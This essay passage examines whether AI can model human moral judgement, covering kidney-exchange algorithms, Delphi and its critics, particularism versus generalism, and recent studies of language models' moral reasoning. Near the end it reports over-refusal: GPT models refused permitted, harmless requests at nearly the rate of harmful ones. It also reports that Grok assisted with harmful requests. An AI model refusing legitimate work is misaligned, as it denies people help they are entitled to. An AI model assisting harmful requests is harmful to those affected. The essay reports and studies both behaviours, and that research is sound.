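Researchers working on kidney exchange have used public judgements more cautiously. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and often several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used people's judgements only to break these ties.

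The researchers began by asking 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. They kept the three most popular: age, health problems linked to behaviour, and general health. Having dependants came fourth, with eighteen responses in favour and five against, but they dropped it because it was so much less popular than the third. This would have excluded the argument of the 58-year-old who looks after her disabled brother, based on what 100 people thought of in about nine minutes each. The instructions had also mentioned age as an example, which the researchers acknowledged probably increased its count.

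Next, 289 people compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. Freedman and colleagues turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which was designed for contests between players:

P(patient A chosen over patient B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a similar patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 81% of people would choose the healthy patient. Both Freedman and colleagues and Noothigattu and colleagues warned against concluding from such scores that the healthy patient's life is worth four times as much. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the matches hardly changed. So, at least for breaking ties, the order of the scores mattered much more than their size.

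In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. But when the scores were used, the highest-scoring type of patient matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type, a 70-year-old with skin cancer in remission who had been a heavy drinker. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues called the work a proof of concept and said a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and doctors in setting the weights.

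These methods assume that people would give the same answers on another day. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Groups of 30 and 82 people judged pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs were repeated, with the patients and their features shown in a different order. In the second group, people gave the same answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the pair. When opinion was divided, they departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. People were also less consistent on cases they found difficult. The second group had to confirm each choice and changed it in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental choices explain little of the inconsistency.

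Such inconsistency need not change which option wins a large survey. Suppose 60% of the public usually favour patient A, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. A single survey would find about 57% for patient A (0.6 × 0.86 + 0.4 × 0.14), so patient A would still win, but by a smaller margin. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise in their data to cancel out, which is reasonable if the noise is random. It is less reasonable for a model of one person or a small committee.

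Some of the wavering may reflect a change of mind rather than noise. Someone who reverses her answer within one sitting has probably not changed her moral outlook, but someone who switches in the second week and keeps to her new answer may have thought about it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines this problem with a similar design, repeating six kidney cases both within and across sessions. A model that averages all of a person's answers would treat her earlier view and her considered one as equally good evidence.

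For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. For example, a man might think it matters whether a patient has children but not how many. A linear model would count four children four times as much as one. The model might still predict most of his choices, but he would have good reason to reject it as an explanation of them.

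Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in this area, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a lot of human oversight. The sample is too small to show how common these responses are, but it does show that stable, linear preferences describe some people poorly. A more flexible model could handle the thresholds. The changes of mind are harder to model because they came from discussing the cases, and a survey of quick choices includes no discussion.

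### Delphi's 1.7 million judgements

Moral Machine's voters could express only what its features allowed. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, seemed to remove that limit by letting users type in almost any situation in ordinary English and get a short verdict. Its verdict was "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing one to please a child.

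Delphi's developers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million entries that includes variants they produced automatically, for instance by negating a statement. About 1.5 million of the entries came from Social Chemistry, a set of rules of thumb about everyday life. The rest came from short moral stories, social media posts that annotators had checked for bias, and a set of clear-cut ethical cases. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) traced many of the situations to Reddit, including a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Crowdworkers supplied the judgements, and where the datasets recorded who they were, most were white and American.

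Delphi's developers trained it to predict the crowdworkers' judgement of each description. They started with an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on common-sense questions, and adjusted it until its answers resembled the crowdworkers'. Each answer had a label (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a phrase such as "it's rude". On examples it had not seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, the strongest general model in the comparison and now several generations old. But the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the score measures how well Delphi predicted the judgements of people like its annotators on questions like the ones they had answered.

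Members of the public soon asked Delphi other kinds of questions. Its first version condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, reported that it called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children acceptable but spending $15 billion wasteful. They described each verdict as a statistical amalgam of crowdworkers' often conflicting opinions about situations described in similar words.

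In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) put adapted versions of standard morality questionnaires to Delphi to look for a pattern in its verdicts. The answers ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists have found similar priorities among young, liberal and highly educated people in the West, the groups that probably supplied most of the annotations. But Delphi condemned all five examples of disgusting but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dead dog, which people who base their morality on autonomy tend to tolerate. The datasets also did not record the annotators' politics, so the researchers inferred them from studies of crowdworkers in general.

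A single verdict hides a lot of disagreement. An early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" to a question about abortion, and a later version answered "It's acceptable". Neither answer reflected the division found in a 2021 poll, in which 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most.

### When a prediction becomes a ruling

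Delphi's developers described it as a model of what people think, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs moral judgements is normative whatever its makers intend, because to call an act wrong is to say that people should not do it. If a poll finds that most Americans disapprove of something, we can still ask whether they are right. The answer "It's wrong" omits whose view it is and how many people share it, so it reads as a moral verdict.

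This objection is sound, but it applies mainly to the form of the answer. If Delphi had reported that 59% of a named group approved, its answer would have been descriptive. A self-driving car has to act on one answer, so reporting a percentage would not be enough.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. People at a fair once guessed the weight of an ox, and the average of their guesses was very close to the truth. This worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that moral questions have no such answer, and that the average opinion often just reflects the status quo. They cite prejudice against Roma people, a majority view in some parts of Europe. A model trained on the majority's judgements there would learn the prejudice as common sense.

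A defender of averaging could cite a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem requires that there be a right answer, but nobody has to be able to check it. It also requires independence, and people who grew up with the same prejudice do not make independent mistakes. Averaging therefore removes individual errors but keeps shared ones, which most need someone to argue against them.

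Talat and colleagues' most serious charge is that a model like Delphi leaves no room for contestation. Societies abandoned slavery and came to accept gay people because dissenters argued with the majority. Deriving norms from existing judgements appeals to the majority but gives nobody a chance to take part or argue back, a combination they call "populism without democracy". It also leaves nobody to answer for the result. Crowdworkers can defend their own judgements, but none of them made Delphi's judgement about a new case, and Delphi's developers say they do not necessarily endorse the judgements it learned from.

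### The Delphi team's answer

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues gave their fullest reply in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). They argue that a system built from principles depends heavily on the values of the researchers who choose them, and that building it from many people's judgements reduces this dependence. They trace the method to the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for moral principles in the patterns of people's judgements about particular cases. They accept that crowds share prejudices, and want machines to correct prejudiced judgements with principles, in a way similar to Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium.

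Delphi's developers tested it for prejudice by pairing 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements, most often those about people's wealth or class. The rate fell to 0.7% after new crowdworkers corrected the answers to 78,131 questions that the public had typed into the demonstration, and the team retrained the model on the corrections. A further version combined Delphi's predictions with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert and searched for the most consistent overall verdict. It did better on questions designed to cause errors and slightly worse on ordinary ones, and a reader could see which rule or prediction had led to a verdict.

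This answers part of the critique, since Delphi's users objected and the model changed. Jiang and colleagues also say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how people should live. But Rawls's 1951 proposal counted only the judgements of competent judges who had looked into the facts, felt certain of their view and would hold to it at other times. The contested kidney answers that Boerstler and colleagues collected would often fail the last condition, and a crowdworker labelling one-line descriptions has few facts to look into.

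The human rights test also gives the critics some support, because the standard the team used to correct the average, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, came from deliberation. Delegates from many countries argued over it for about two years before the United Nations adopted it in 1948.

### Is a survey a vote?

Aggregation has a democratic justification that does not depend on crowds being wise. People who disagree about how to treat each other often have to act before they agree, and voting lets them do so without giving anyone's opinion extra weight. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that majority voting respects people as equals because it doesn't require them to pretend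 that they agree. On this view, a vote concludes deliberation rather than replacing it, and the losers accept the result because the procedure was fair and they can try again.

The argument is good, but it doesn't support a system like Noothigattu and colleagues', because people hadn't voted for it. Moral Machine's creators built it to study how people think about such dilemmas, and the idea of using the answers to automate decisions came later. The 1.3 million "voters" had no reason to think they were setting a policy. Nobody had campaigned, and anyone who didn't come across the website had no say. Most of Delphi's crowdworkers were labelling data for other projects.

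A project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, came much closer to a vote. Some of the same researchers used the method to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, all with a stake in the result. Many compared up to 100 pairs, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. These voters knew the work and could complain to people they dealt with if the system sent food to the wrong place.

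### Running the survey again

A survey records opinion at one time, but researchers can repeat it. Awad and colleagues expected that preferences might change once self-driving cars had killed people, and presented their data as a baseline for measuring any change. A new survey would give the voting-based system new weights, and the designers could publish all 23 for anyone to dispute. The claim that such models rule out contestation is therefore too strong if it means that a record of opinion at one time necessarily excludes later dissent. An election result is also such a record, but it stays contestable because the law fixes a date for the next election, whereas no law or promise required anyone to consult the public again about Moral Machine or Delphi.

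Repeating a survey also has limits, even on a fixed schedule. Freedman and colleagues' second survey could run every year without revealing that people had come to care about dependants, because none of its eight imaginary patients has any. Someone would first have to add dependants to the list of patient attributes. Delphi had no such list, but a user who disagreed with a verdict could not enter a reason and have it considered.

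A repeated survey also registers dissent only after it has spread. If one of 1.3 million respondents changes her mind, the average moves by less than a millionth of her own change, however good her reasons are. In a meeting she could give those reasons and persuade the others, as Clive Grawe tried to do in Dallas. The next survey can measure how many people she convinced, but the argument itself has to take place outside the survey.

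General-purpose chatbots have largely replaced systems like Delphi. Their developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, fit a model to the choices (often with the same Bradley-Terry formula that Freedman and colleagues used) and train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. They combine this with written norms and routinely collect new ratings for new versions. Jiang and colleagues point to research on "pluralistic" alignment, which tries to represent a wider range of values than one average can.

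Frequent retraining makes it easier for a model to reflect changes in opinion. But millions of people already use chatbots to help them make decisions, and some of them will later be asked to rate a chatbot's answers. If these raters picked up their views from earlier versions, their ratings will partly measure the old model's influence, which developers could mistake for public agreement.

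## Can practical judgement be written as rules or learned from cases?

Developers who give a chatbot written norms rely on it to apply them to requests the developers never imagined. A person who does this well has practical judgement, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and what one should do. Philosophers have argued since Aristotle about whether practical judgement is codifiable, meaning that all of it can be stated in advance as rules, which people could then read and dispute. If it isn't codifiable, a machine might still learn it from examples, as a child does, but critics would have much less to read and dispute.

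### Rules for applying rules

Aristotle held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part". We should be angry with the right people and to the right degree, but no formula settles how far a person can stray from this before she deserves blame. That depends on the details of the case, so Aristotle concluded that "judgment depends on perception" (quoted in *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016).

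In 1781 Immanuel Kant argued that rules can never fully replace judgement. To follow a rule, a person has to recognise that her case is of the kind the rule covers. She could use a second rule to recognise it, but then she would have to apply that rule too, and so on without end. At some point she must judge without a rule. Kant remarked that a doctor or a judge can know many excellent rules and still blunder when applying them. This argument is compatible with moral principles, and Kant himself believed in a supreme moral law that binds everybody.

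MedEthEx, the program for treatment refusals, runs into the same regress when it leaves a doctor to decide whether a refusal is fully autonomous. The designers could add a rule that depressed patients do not refuse autonomously, but the doctor would then have to decide whether the man with the facial growth is depressed or has accurately understood how people treat him. A questionnaire with a cut-off score would end the regress, because a computer can compare two numbers without interpreting anything, but nobody would then check whether the questionnaire suits this man.

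John McDowell's 1979 article "Virtue and Reason" argues that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and that no code can replace it. However carefully she wrote down what kindness demands, a case would eventually arise in which following the code mechanically struck her as wrong. McDowell used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that her judgements can be more than a string of reactions even without a rule behind them. A pupil who has learned to count in twos reaches 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and sincerely believes he is doing the same thing as before. Repeating the rule "add two" won't help, because he thinks he is following it. Even in arithmetic, people rely on shared training and a shared sense of what counts as the same, and McDowell saw no reason to call ethical judgement irrational for relying on them too.

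The comparison is weak in one respect, because nearly everyone continues the series in the same way. Patients and surgeons, by contrast, argued for ten years about how much age should count in kidney allocation, with no shared sense of fairness to settle the question.

### A reason that changes sides

Ross thought that a duty can lose to a stronger one but always counts in the same direction. In the programs built on Moral Machine votes and on Ross's duties, each feature or duty likewise counts in the same direction in every case. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known critic of moral principles, holds instead that a feature can count for an act in one case, count against it in another and make no difference in a third. This view is called the holism of reasons. People who reject or play down moral principles on such grounds are called particularists, and their opponents are called generalists.

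What a reason for belief supports can clearly change with context. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy points out that if something looks red to you, this is normally a reason to think it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that swaps red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to think it is blue. It is then no reason at all to think the thing is red, rather than a reason outweighed by a stronger one.

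Dancy's moral example is illegality. The fact that parking in an ambulance bay is illegal counts against doing it. But in Virginia in 1960, state law made it a crime for a White man and a Black woman to marry. If such a couple want to protest against the law, the fact that it forbids their marriage is part of their reason for marrying openly. The risk of prison is a reason for caution, but if we imagine that risk away, it is hard to say how illegality counts against the wedding at all, even as a reason outweighed by justice.

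A formula can represent the reversal. Let *I* be 1 if an act is illegal and *U* be 1 if the law in question is unjust, and otherwise 0. With invented weights:

Score = −2 × *I* + 5 × *I* × *U*

A formula can give parking in the ambulance bay −2 and the marriage +3, but it then also gives +3 to a secret wedding, which protests against nothing, and to an open one that would bring violence on the couple's relatives. Each correction needs another term. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a particularist sees no reason to expect a list of twenty to be complete. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces much of the view's appeal to experience, since philosophers have searched for centuries without finding codifying principles that are widely accepted.

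### What generalists say in reply

One reply is that the driver's full reason is that parking there would break a law with a legitimate purpose, and that breaking such a law never counts in favour of anything. Dancy would say that the law's legitimacy is a background condition that lets illegality count as a reason, not part of the reason. The distinction hardly matters to a programmer, because the program has to check for legitimacy either way. "Legitimate" is a moral word, so somebody has to judge whether it applies, which restarts Kant's regress.

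Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a better argument for generalism. A principle can list the conditions under which a reason reverses, as the formula does, so such reversals don't show that there are no principles. Particularists must also claim that no finite list could include all the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes principled particularism, the view that a principle explains every moral truth but no finite set of principles explains them all. On this view, a programmer could not write down a complete set of principles, just as if there were none.

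The philosopher Brad Hooker argues that particularism would be bad for us even if we could live by it, because we need to know what other people will do. Suppose Gerry, a generalist, and Patty, a particularist, each promise to drive you to hospital next month. Gerry holds that promises always count, while Patty will decide on the day whether this one does. Dancy can answer that Patty is predictable if she judges reasons well. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews grants this but notes that it is still easier to predict what follows from a set of principles. Principles make institutions easier to predict too. A kidney patient can predict her score from the formula, but could hardly have predicted a decision by the Seattle committee.

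Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the most direct argument for codifiability in 2000. Children learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to cases they have never met. If right acts had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, the children's success would be a miracle. They conclude that a pattern must connect the ordinary facts of a case to the verdict, even if it is very complicated and nobody can state it.

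Dancy answers by comparing the concept of cruelty to the word "and". Competent speakers understand "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?", though no core meaning unites these uses. They have learned a range of contributions that the word can make, and they can extend it to new sentences. On his view, someone who understands cruelty has learned a similar range.

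This explains what moral knowledge might feel like, but it doesn't really answer the argument. A brain is finite, and something in it turns the facts of a new case into a verdict, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that each competent judge embodies some pattern. But two judges may embody different patterns, and neither may be able to write theirs down. Similarly, English speakers recognise a grammatical sentence at once, though linguists still have no complete grammar of English.

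### What a trained network changes

Language models now write grammatical English, though nobody gave them a complete grammar. This undermines what both sides of the older debate tended to assume, that a machine could have only as much judgement as people could spell out for it. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who runs experiments on AI, recalls in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* regarding machine ethics as mostly a waste of time until about 2022. Lazar now thinks that AI agents that act across many kinds of situation need to recognise reasons for themselves, because nobody can write enough rules for them, just as nobody can for people.

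A very small network shows how training gets round the need for a stated rule. A typical unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. Let one unit compute

*h* = max(0, *I* + *U* − 1)

This is 1 when the act is illegal and the law unjust, and 0 otherwise. If the network's final score is −2 × *I* + 5 × *h*, it gives the same answers as the formula for the ambulance bay and the marriage. But no programmer has to think of *h*, because given enough examples with verdicts attached, training adjusts the weights until some unit or combination of units computes it. A large model has billions of weights and can learn exceptions to exceptions that nobody has described.

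*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) gives some evidence that language models have learned patterns of this kind. The researchers varied the consequences of an act, the emotional vividness of the case and the closeness of the people involved, and nearly all of the 22 models tested changed their judgements significantly. The researchers could also increase or reduce this sensitivity by altering activity inside the networks, without writing a rule about when context should count.

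So a computer may still be able to compute what people cannot codify. In one sense the trained network is a code, because it consists of fixed numbers and a procedure for combining them. But philosophers on both sides generally refuse to call any function from facts to verdicts a moral principle. Their reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are that such a function may contain a great deal of irrelevant information, combine an enormous number of alternatives and explain nothing. A patient who objects to MedEthEx can point to one of its four conditions and say why it is wrong, but she can't do this with a network's billion weights.

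Particularists would say she can argue without a rule. When two people disagree about a case, Dancy suggests, one of them can bring up a simpler case and ask whether it helps them understand the disputed one. The other need not accept that a feature works the same way in both cases, but has to say something about the difference. People can test a network in a similar way, by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it changes for no good reason, they have found a fault, but they depend on the developer to correct it. The developer usually does this by further training, which may alter verdicts on cases nobody had complained about.

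### Where formulas beat experts

Psychologists have much older evidence that people overrate judgement nobody can put into words. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in nearly half the studies and clearly worse in only eight.

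Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that experts' predictions were often less accurate than a sum that gave every relevant factor the same weight. Even random weights did better on average, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. People judge the same facts differently from day to day and let one striking fact dominate, whereas a sum always gives the same result. But Dawes still needed experts to say which factors to include and in which direction each one counted, and Dancy denies that a moral consideration always counts in the same direction.

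Meehl also described the kind of case that particularists care about. A formula might give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Such exceptions exist, but the studies suggest that experts think they have found one far too often. Staff who departed from the kidney ranking for thousands of organs may have made the same mistake, though nobody can tell from the totals alone.

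These results depend on everyone agreeing which outcome to predict. Researchers can check whether a parolee was arrested again and count who forecast it correctly. Dawes reported that how often couples made love minus how often they argued predicted their ratings of their own happiness. That formula may well predict the ratings better than a marriage counsellor would, but it does not determine whether the couple ought to stay together. Clive Grawe's dispute with the planners in Dallas was not about forecasts either, and no later event could show which side was correct.

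A program can also predict moral verdicts, as Delphi did, but then its accuracy is just its agreement with whoever gave them.

### Performance and competence

Most tests of language models' ethics have measured this kind of agreement. For *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, such as the opinion of crowdworkers or experts. All but one asked for verdicts, 33 asked for justifications, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree on most hard moral questions, so there is no single answer to score against. They would instead test whether a model's verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can justify them,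 and whether it treats similar cases alike.

In a 2026 article in Nature, Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable). According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed one of the team, they think current tests show only performance. One difficulty, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may have been trained on the test case and many discussions of it, and an answer that imitates those discussions can look just like one that results from reasoning about the case.

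Haas and colleagues propose testing models on cases that are unlikely to appear in any training text, and varying those cases in ways that should and should not matter. For example, a competent model should recognise that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and that it makes no difference whether the day is Monday or Tuesday. They cite earlier research in which brittle models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or required a short reply in the model's own words. They also think that competence may look different in different cultures, which better test questions cannot settle.

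*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a more demanding sense of competence that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it. McDowell's kind person is competent in this sense. The less demanding sense is more useful to someone who wants to contest a hospital's advice system, because it concerns whether giving the system a good reason would make any difference.

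### Burying the relevant facts

Tests usually leave out perceiving which facts matter, the step Aristotle thought was central. A typical test case is a short paragraph in which nearly every sentence matters, so its writer has already picked out the relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues found that only one of their 69 studies clearly made models do this from a raw stream of information. They compare the rest to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%.

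*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how much this helps. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered questions about 12 published cases, covering which features mattered, how much and why, what to conclude, and what else would be useful to know. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers selected the best human answer to each case. Then 590 people compared the answers in pairs. On every question, all six models did at least as well as the human respondents.

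For the second experiment, the researchers chose 12 unpublished accounts of everyday situations, removed morally loaded words and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. They also recruited professional philosophers. A new group of 586 people judged the answers. The table shows how each model compared with the non-experts at identifying the features that mattered.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
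|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better | No clear difference |
| o1 | Better | No clear difference |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better | Worse |
| DeepSeek V3 | Better | Worse |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | Worse |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The differences were modest. The researchers estimated that a judge would prefer GPT-4o's list of features to the human one about 58% of the time in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time in the second. The models' weakness was in identifying features and, for some models, in weighing the ones they had identified. Once the features were listed, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

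The reversal has more than one possible explanation. The second set of cases was new as well as noisy, so the models may have lost an advantage they had from seeing the first set in training. Twelve cases is also very few. The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any question, which might mean that studying ethics does not sharpen moral perception, or that members of the public are poor judges of philosophers' answers.

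In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found a cruder failure in three small open models and GPT-4.1, all from 2024 or 2025. They put a short, irrelevant story, such as one about a foul smell, before each case. In cases with a clearly right answer, unpleasant stories lowered one small model's probability of choosing it by about 30 percentage points on average. Most of this drop came from adding any story at all, since the largest drop relative to an emotionally neutral story was 9 points. People have similar weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that the order in which people read hypothetical cases affects their judgements, even if they are professional philosophers.

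### Newer models

Later results are much better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 computer-generated cases. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then listed them again after the researchers had added irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat. Software scored how closely the two lists matched in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, and a tiny model included as a check often scored that low.

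The irrelevant material changed how many features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this was mainly a change of format, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to tell. Suppose a model lists eight features of a clean case and, in the noisy version, keeps seven but drops the one that should decide the matter. If the seven match at 0.87 and the dropped feature has only a chance resemblance of 0.61 to another feature on the new list, the average is still 0.84. The researchers also point out that a model that gave the same bland list for every case would look perfectly stable. Their test can detect when noise distracts a model, but a good score does not establish that the model identified what mattered.

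Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined a discouraging result from 2025. Philosophers had written a rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas, listing the points a good analysis should cover, and leading models' answers earned only about 60% to 75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics, as the philosophers had. On 100 of the dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6's rubrics captured 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics, compared with 70.9% for its ordinary answers. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke the project's own instructions. Rewriting these rubrics raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

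This is good evidence that the earlier test underrated the models, but weaker evidence that they have practical judgement. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7% with its rubrics, nearly as much as Claude Opus 4.6, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.1%. Writing a rubric seems to test how many standard considerations a model can list, and even weak models know most of them. Kant's doctor, who knows many excellent rules but can still misapply them, could presumably write a good rubric too. Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics show knowledge and that organising it into a sound answer is a different ability.

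In the essay on frontier models, Lazar concludes that picking out the relevant features of a written case "basically seems solved", though the test may not be demanding enough. Lazar is less confident about video, where nobody has already summarised the situation in a few hundred words, and about coherence across many judgements. To measure coherence, Lazar's group wrote seven versions of a statement, each with more of the quality that made it worth choosing, and had models choose between each version and an unrelated alternative. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as the statement improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for one trained only to predict text. If a model's choices are incoherent, a critic who wins an argument about one case can't be sure that the model will decide the next one differently.

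The group also tested models on cases much like the Virginia marriage, in which people wanted help getting round a rule that was unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, and helping would harm nobody. The researchers added control cases in which a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both, as if breaking any rule counted against an act. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, erred the other way and helped with many of the harmful requests. Gemini and Claude drew the distinction better, though they too refused some people they should have helped. Lazar doubts that the GPT models were unable to tell the difference, and suspects that they had learned to defer to authority from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Anyone can read and dispute that document, but the researchers needed purpose-built cases to find out what the models had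 learned.

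## Can moral disagreement itself be represented in a formal model?

OpenAI's specification contains norms but not the objections to them, so anyone who objects has to do so in an article, a letter or a meeting. Kidney formulas and survey averages also produce an answer without representing the argument about it. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1990s, build systems that compute with the objections. Their work is the best evidence that a formal model can keep a moral disagreement open.

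### The last word

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung defined an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The content of the arguments plays no part in the calculation. In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war dispute who is blocking peace talks. The first complains that the other's government does not recognise hers. The second replies that her government does not recognise his either, so the two arguments attack each other. She then attacks his reply by adding that his is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it.

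A program can find the grounded extension, the most cautious set of acceptable arguments, by first accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Here it accepts the charge of terrorism, rejects the reply and so accepts the original complaint. Without the charge, the grounded extension would be empty, because the complaint and the reply attack each other and the program would have no unattacked argument to start from. It could still list two preferred extensions, one for each speaker. These are the largest sets of arguments that contain no conflict and can answer every attack on them. The framework can therefore represent a dispute without settling it, unlike a weighted sum.

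Dung takes the principle from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." Under this principle, the program accepts the charge of terrorism in the example because nobody answers it, whether or not it is true. It would still accept the charge if the second speaker had a good answer but nobody let him give it.

### Hal and Carla

People can agree on the facts and still disagree after discussion. One person may want higher taxes for the sake of equality and another lower taxes to reward enterprise, even though each thinks both aims are good. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, extended Dung's frameworks to represent such disagreements. In a value-based argumentation framework, each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Value-based Argumentation* that an attack succeeds unless the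 audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacking argument's value.

The main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before he collapses into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of her insulin. Bench-Capon's 2003 paper *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* represents the dispute with four arguments.

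| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: people may use someone else's property to save their own life | Life | Nothing |
| Ownership: it is wrong to infringe another person's property rights | Property | Necessity |
| Compensation: if Hal pays Carla back, he has not infringed her rights | Property | Ownership |
| Poverty: Hal may take the insulin even if he cannot pay, because nobody should die for being poor | Life | Compensation |

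An audience that ranks life above property accepts the poverty argument, which nothing attacks, and so rejects the compensation argument. The ownership argument then stands, but its attack on the necessity argument fails because necessity promotes life, the higher value. This audience therefore concludes that Hal may take the insulin without having to pay.

An audience that ranks property above life also accepts the poverty argument, but for this audience its attack on the compensation argument fails. The compensation argument then defeats the ownership argument, which is the only one attacking the necessity argument. The necessity argument is therefore accepted, so Hal may take the insulin but owes Carla for it.

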